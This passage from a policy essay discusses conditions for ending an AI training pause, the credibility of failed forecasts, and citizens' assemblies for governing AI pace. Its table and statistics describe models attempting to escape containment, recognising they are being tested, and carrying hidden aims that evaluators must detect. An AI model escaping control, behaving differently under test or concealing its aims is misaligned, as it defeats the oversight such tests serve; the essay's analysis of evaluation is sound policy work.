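Many supporters of a pause want it to end when a condition is met instead of on a set date. In September, Quinnipiac University asked Americans whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 77% chose one or the other. OpenAI announced a pause that month and, according to SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*, would resume when stricter safeguards were ready, which left the company to judge its own work.

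A law would have to be more precise. The table lists hypothetical conditions for training a model with up to three times as much computation as today's largest. Companies would have to meet all of them before training began. Each further increase would need new tests.

| What companies must show | Possible test | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Models stay within their limits | No attempt to escape in 10,000 varied trials | A model may recognise that it is in a test |
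| Evaluators can find hidden aims | They detect nine in ten that another team has deliberately trained into models | Aims that arise by accident may be harder to find |
| Thieves cannot copy the model | Government hackers fail to steal it in three months | A foreign state may have better hackers |
| Independent experts are satisfied | Seven of nine panel members agree | Whoever appoints the panel can influence the answer |

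Even 10,000 successful trials are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A model with a 0.03% chance of trying to escape in each trial would still pass all of them about 5% of the time. A company that ran this model on a million similar tasks a day could expect 300 escape attempts daily. To rule out even one attempt a day with 95% confidence, evaluators would need about three million successful trials.

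People disagree about whether tests on one generation of AI reveal much about the next, so some will find these conditions too weak and others too strict. Legislators would also have to decide what happens if nobody can tell whether companies have met the conditions. If the pause then continues, it may become a permanent ban, and if it lapses, companies have little reason to help design better tests.

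### Predictions that fail

A long effort can also lose credibility when its forecasts turn out to be wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed many people, but far fewer than that. In 1980 he accepted a bet with the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become scarcer and more expensive. Their prices fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon in 1990. Environmental laws survived, but opponents have cited these mistakes ever since as a reason to ignore other warnings.

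Thomas Kelly's archival research, published in 2025, casts doubt on a study that psychologists long took as evidence that a failed prophecy could strengthen a movement. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and colleagues, described a small group that expected a great flood in December 1954 and tried harder to win converts after it did not come. Kelly found that the group had already been seeking converts before the flood was due, and that it fell apart soon afterwards.

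The dates in several AI forecasts will soon pass. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months. If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, critics will probably call it a failed prediction and leave out the word "could". Preventing a disaster might also make the warnings look mistaken. Programmers spent years repairing computers that might have misread the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary.

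Yudkowsky and Soares reduce this risk by predicting what will happen if someone builds superintelligence, without saying when. Others give probabilities, which are more honest but hard to test. Suppose someone thinks the risk of extinction over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or 0.5%. If humanity survives, that person should still think there is about a 47% chance that the 10% figure was right. Forecasters can earn more trust by also predicting things people can check within a year or two, such as how much research AI will automate, and by publishing their errors, as Lifland and his colleagues did.

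### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Someone has to decide whether companies have met the conditions for going faster, and both companies and governments have reasons to favour one answer. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), an essay by the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Members of such assemblies are ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations.

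Landemore and Tang see the AI race as a trust game, like a hunt in which a group can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. They think companies and governments can reassure one another only with inspections and a witness all sides trust. Evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits cannot reassure a rival government. But reassurance would not be enough for a player who really prefers racing.

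The OECD had counted almost 600 citizens' assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. Their influence has varied greatly.

| Assembly | Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2004 (160 citizens) | A new voting system | 58% of voters agreed, but the law required 60% |
| Ireland, 2016–18 (99 citizens and a judge as chair) | Let parliament legalise abortion | 66% of voters agreed in a referendum |
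| France, 2019–20 (150 citizens) | 149 measures on climate change | The government weakened or dropped many of them |

Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a closer parallel to AI. In 1976 it set up a board of residents to consider research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. The city chose the members, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer, and the riskier experiments stopped while the board worked. The board recommended safeguards instead of a ban, and the city made them law in early 1977. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) argues that clear rules then attracted biotechnology companies, though Harvard and MIT must have attracted them too. The board could settle the matter because the council it advised had power over the laboratories.

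A global assembly would have no such government behind it. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) suggests a more limited body of a hundred randomly selected Americans, who would choose three sets of principles for AI models. The body would have some leverage because companies would have to adopt one of the sets to win federal contracts. The principles would last two years, or be reviewed sooner if AI capabilities changed. They would influence how models behave, but not how quickly companies build stronger ones.

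The United States and China could give a global assembly influence by agreeing in advance that neither would lift a joint limit without the assembly's approval. New members could replace old ones every year or two, so the assembly would keep working after the public had lost interest. But China would have to let its citizens be chosen at random and speak freely, and the United States would have to accept a decision by a mostly non-American assembly. Neither government has shown any sign of agreeing to this.
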